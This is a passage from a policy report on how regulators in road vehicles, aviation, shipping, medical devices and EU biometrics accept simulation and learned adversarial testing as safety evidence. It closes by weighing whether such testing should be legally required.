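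ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones. The search for failures is therefore central to the standard, but developers choose the methods and can use randomised tests and simulation. A learned tester suits this search because each failure it finds makes an unknown hazardous scenario known, though it can't show how many remain unknown.

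ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to AI components in road vehicles. It covers their safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring, and the argument that they are safe enough. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. Simulated tests can be part of the evidence, but developers have to explain why the results apply to the real vehicle.

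UL 4600, first published in 2020 and now in its third edition, is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. It lists many hazards and possible gaps in the argument for developers to consider, but does not require them to drive a set number of test miles or pass a road test. Developers who rely on a simulator have to justify that reliance, since a faulty simulator could hide a hazard. An assessor independent of the project then reviews the safety case. A developer could include a learned test in the safety case, and an assessor could question a safety case without a serious search for unknown failures.

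### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, and it is guidance rather than law. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

Under the guidance, a company that wants approval must define the conditions in which its model will operate and show that its data represent them. It must also test whether the model remains reliable under adverse conditions, including rare combinations at the edge of the permitted range. Simulated data can help cover these cases, but the company must show that they are representative too. EASA reviews the evidence. A learned tester could supply part of the robustness evidence, but the guidance does not require one.

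RTCA, a forum for industry and government, accepted ACAS X by a different route. The system's developers calculated the best instructions with an optimisation method instead of training a network on examples, so it isn't a machine learning system in EASA's sense. Simulation was still essential to its assessment. Random simulations supplied the collision rates, and adaptive stress testing found individual failures. The FAA approves the equipment that manufacturers build to RTCA's standards.

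In aviation, the international standards for collision avoidance systems include a model of typical encounters between aircraft and limit the share of collisions that may remain when aircraft use the system. Because the distribution of encounters is agreed, a regulator can set a numerical limit and different laboratories can check whether a system meets it. Road transport has no such agreed model, so a car manufacturer has to justify its own assumptions about how often fog, low sun and jaywalking occur.

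### Shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been working on a code for autonomous ships. Under its 2025 timetable, a voluntary version was due to be adopted in May 2026 and a mandatory one was due to take effect in January 2032. Until then, the country where a ship is registered largely decides what evidence to accept, often relying on a classification society, a private organisation that sets technical rules for ships and inspects them.

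DNV, one of the largest of these societies, has a guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships that treats simulation as a supplement to sea trials. It also has a recommended practice for establishing confidence in simulation models. Simulation is particularly useful for ships because staging near-collisions at sea is slow and dangerous. The tester of Sitorus and colleagues would fit the guideline, but a developer can also satisfy it with scenarios that people have chosen.

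### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its final, nonbinding guidance on the credibility of computational models in November 2023. Manufacturers can use such models to support a device application, for example by simulating the stress on a hip implant or testing a device on virtual patients. FDA reviewers assess the results.

The manufacturer first states the question the simulation should help answer and how it will use the model. It then assesses the model's risk, based on how much the decision depends on the simulation and how serious a wrong decision would be. Suppose a company simulates an insulin pump before a clinical trial. An error in the simulation may do limited harm if doctors will supervise every patient in the trial. But if the company wants to skip the trial, it needs much stronger evidence for the model, because the same error could reach thousands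 of patients.

That evidence can come from checking the software or from comparing simulated results with bench tests or measurements in patients. The EU's vehicle rules also tie how fully a tool is assessed to the influence of its simulated results and the consequences for human safety.

The FDA's guidance covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms and excludes stand-alone machine learning models. A manufacturer could therefore use it to validate a simulated patient, but not to establish the credibility of a neural network that chooses the insulin dose. For the same reason, it offers little help with simulators that a network has learned from video or other recordings.

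The FDA has accepted simulation in place of some physical tests. In 2008, it allowed researchers to test automatic insulin controllers in the universities of Virginia and Padua's simulator of type 1 diabetes instead of in animals. The controllers still had to go through clinical studies in people. A learned tester could search the same kind of simulator for meals, exercise and sensor errors that lead to dangerously low blood sugar. The credibility guidance neither requires nor describes such a search.

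### Biometrics and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Their providers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and state the accuracy in the instructions for use. They must test each system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. Where appropriate, they must also protect the system against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause an error.

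These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a first group of high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The first group includes remote biometric identification, such as searching for wanted people among faces in a crowd.

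One-to-one face verification is not in the biometric high-risk group if its only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. Ruiz and colleagues tested networks that do this kind of verification. A passport gate that only compares a traveller with the photograph in the passport would probably not be subject to the duties on accuracy and robustness, even though a wrong match could let an impostor across a border. A buyer of such a system can still require a learned test in the contract.

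The provider of a remote identification system can check its own compliance if it has fully applied the relevant official standards. Otherwise, an independent body must assess compliance. The Act doesn't set criteria for how closely a face simulator must match reality, and it doesn't mention learned testing. A provider could use simulated faces to look for weaknesses, but would need photographs to support a claim about accuracy on real people.

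The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have separate EU approval laws. The Commission must take the duties into account when it updates those laws.

### The fields compared

| Field | Status in late 2026 | What simulation can support | What developers must show about the simulator | Who checks | Search for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles, UN | Adopted in June 2026 | Part of the safety case, with track and road tests | Credibility and limits | Approval authorities, or national regulators under their own systems | Permitted |
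| Road vehicles, EU | In force | Safety argument, especially for cases that are hard to stage | Agreement with physical tests, uncertainty, software quality | Approval authority or technical service | Critical scenarios required, learned search permitted |
| Road vehicles, voluntary standards | Published | Evidence in a safety argument | Reasons to trust it for the stated use | Company or outside assessors; independent under UL 4600 | Required in general by ISO 21448, method left open |
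| Aviation, EASA | Non-binding guidance | Evidence of robustness | Representative data | EASA | Tests under adverse conditions expected, learned search permitted |
| Shipping | IMO timetable plus class guidelines | Supplement to sea trials | Confidence in the model for its purpose | Flag state and classification society | Permitted |
| Medical devices, FDA | Non-binding guidance | Device testing, sometimes in place of animal trials | Evidence in proportion to the model's risk | FDA | Unmentioned |
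| Biometrics, EU AI Act | High-risk duties start in December 2027 | Supporting evidence | No specific criteria | Provider or independent body | Testing required, learned search unmentioned |

The table shows that a developer may have to prove that each simulated case is realistic without having to prove that it searched thoroughly for cases where the system fails. A manufacturer with an excellent simulator could run 1,000 easy cases, meet most of the requirements for the simulator and still miss a serious weakness, and whether anyone noticed would depend on the assessor.

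### Whether to make learned testing mandatory

The argument for a requirement is that fixed tests are weak. Kalra and Paddock showed that road testing alone would take far too long to establish a low death rate. Manufacturers can also prepare for tests they know in advance, so a car that passes a test with a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h may still fail when the pedestrian hesitates. Uesato and colleagues argue for adversarial searches because ordinary testing can miss catastrophic failures. Liu and colleagues propose an accelerated test that outside assessors could run on any company's car. These researchers support the methods, but requiring them by law needs its own justification.

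The lack of an agreed measure of search effort is a serious objection. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that measures of coverage become hard to compute when there are many parameters. A law that required only "an adequate search" would leave companies and authorities to argue about what was adequate.

Requiring a fixed number of runs would not solve this because the result depends on the tester. Suppose the law requires 10,000 simulated runs without a failure. On the same car, one company's tester finds a failure in 1 of every 1,000 runs on average, and another's finds one in 100,000. If the runs are independent, the car has a 0.005% chance of passing with the first tester and a 90% chance with the second. Companies would have a strong incentive to choose the weaker tester. An authority could prescribe one tester for everyone, but developers would then learn to pass its tests.

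Cost is a weaker objection, at least for simple simulators. Each training run in Sitorus and colleagues' ship experiment took about 9,500 core-hours, which would cost less than $500 at an assumed price of five cents per core-hour. Detailed simulators cost much more, and so do the engineers who validate them and examine the failures. A small company might struggle to pay for this, but a manufacturer that wants to sell driverless cars should be able to afford a search.

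Companies also have legitimate reasons not to hand over their software, and an assessor will need their help to connect a tester to a proprietary simulator. These problems have partial solutions. An assessor may be able to control the simulator through random seeds alone, as Lee and colleagues did with ACAS X. Regulation 2022/1426 lets manufacturers keep confidential safety analyses on their own premises as long as the authority can inspect them there. An assessor could likewise run a hidden tester on the manufacturer's premises.

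The UN rules rely on a safety case rather than strict test methods, so requiring a particular test algorithm would fit poorly with them. They do not rule out learned testing, and authorities can still ask how a manufacturer searched for failures.

On balance, the objections are much stronger against a legal pass mark than against a duty to search and report. Under such a duty, a company would disclose which testers it used, their budgets, the failures they found and how well they detected planted faults. It would also report the results of random testing with the same budget, which would show whether a tester did any better than chance. EU authorities already have some of the powers needed to act on such a report. They choose the parameters for the physical tests and can request additional scenarios within the vehicle's operating conditions, so they could have a manufacturer repeat its worst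 simulated failures on a track.
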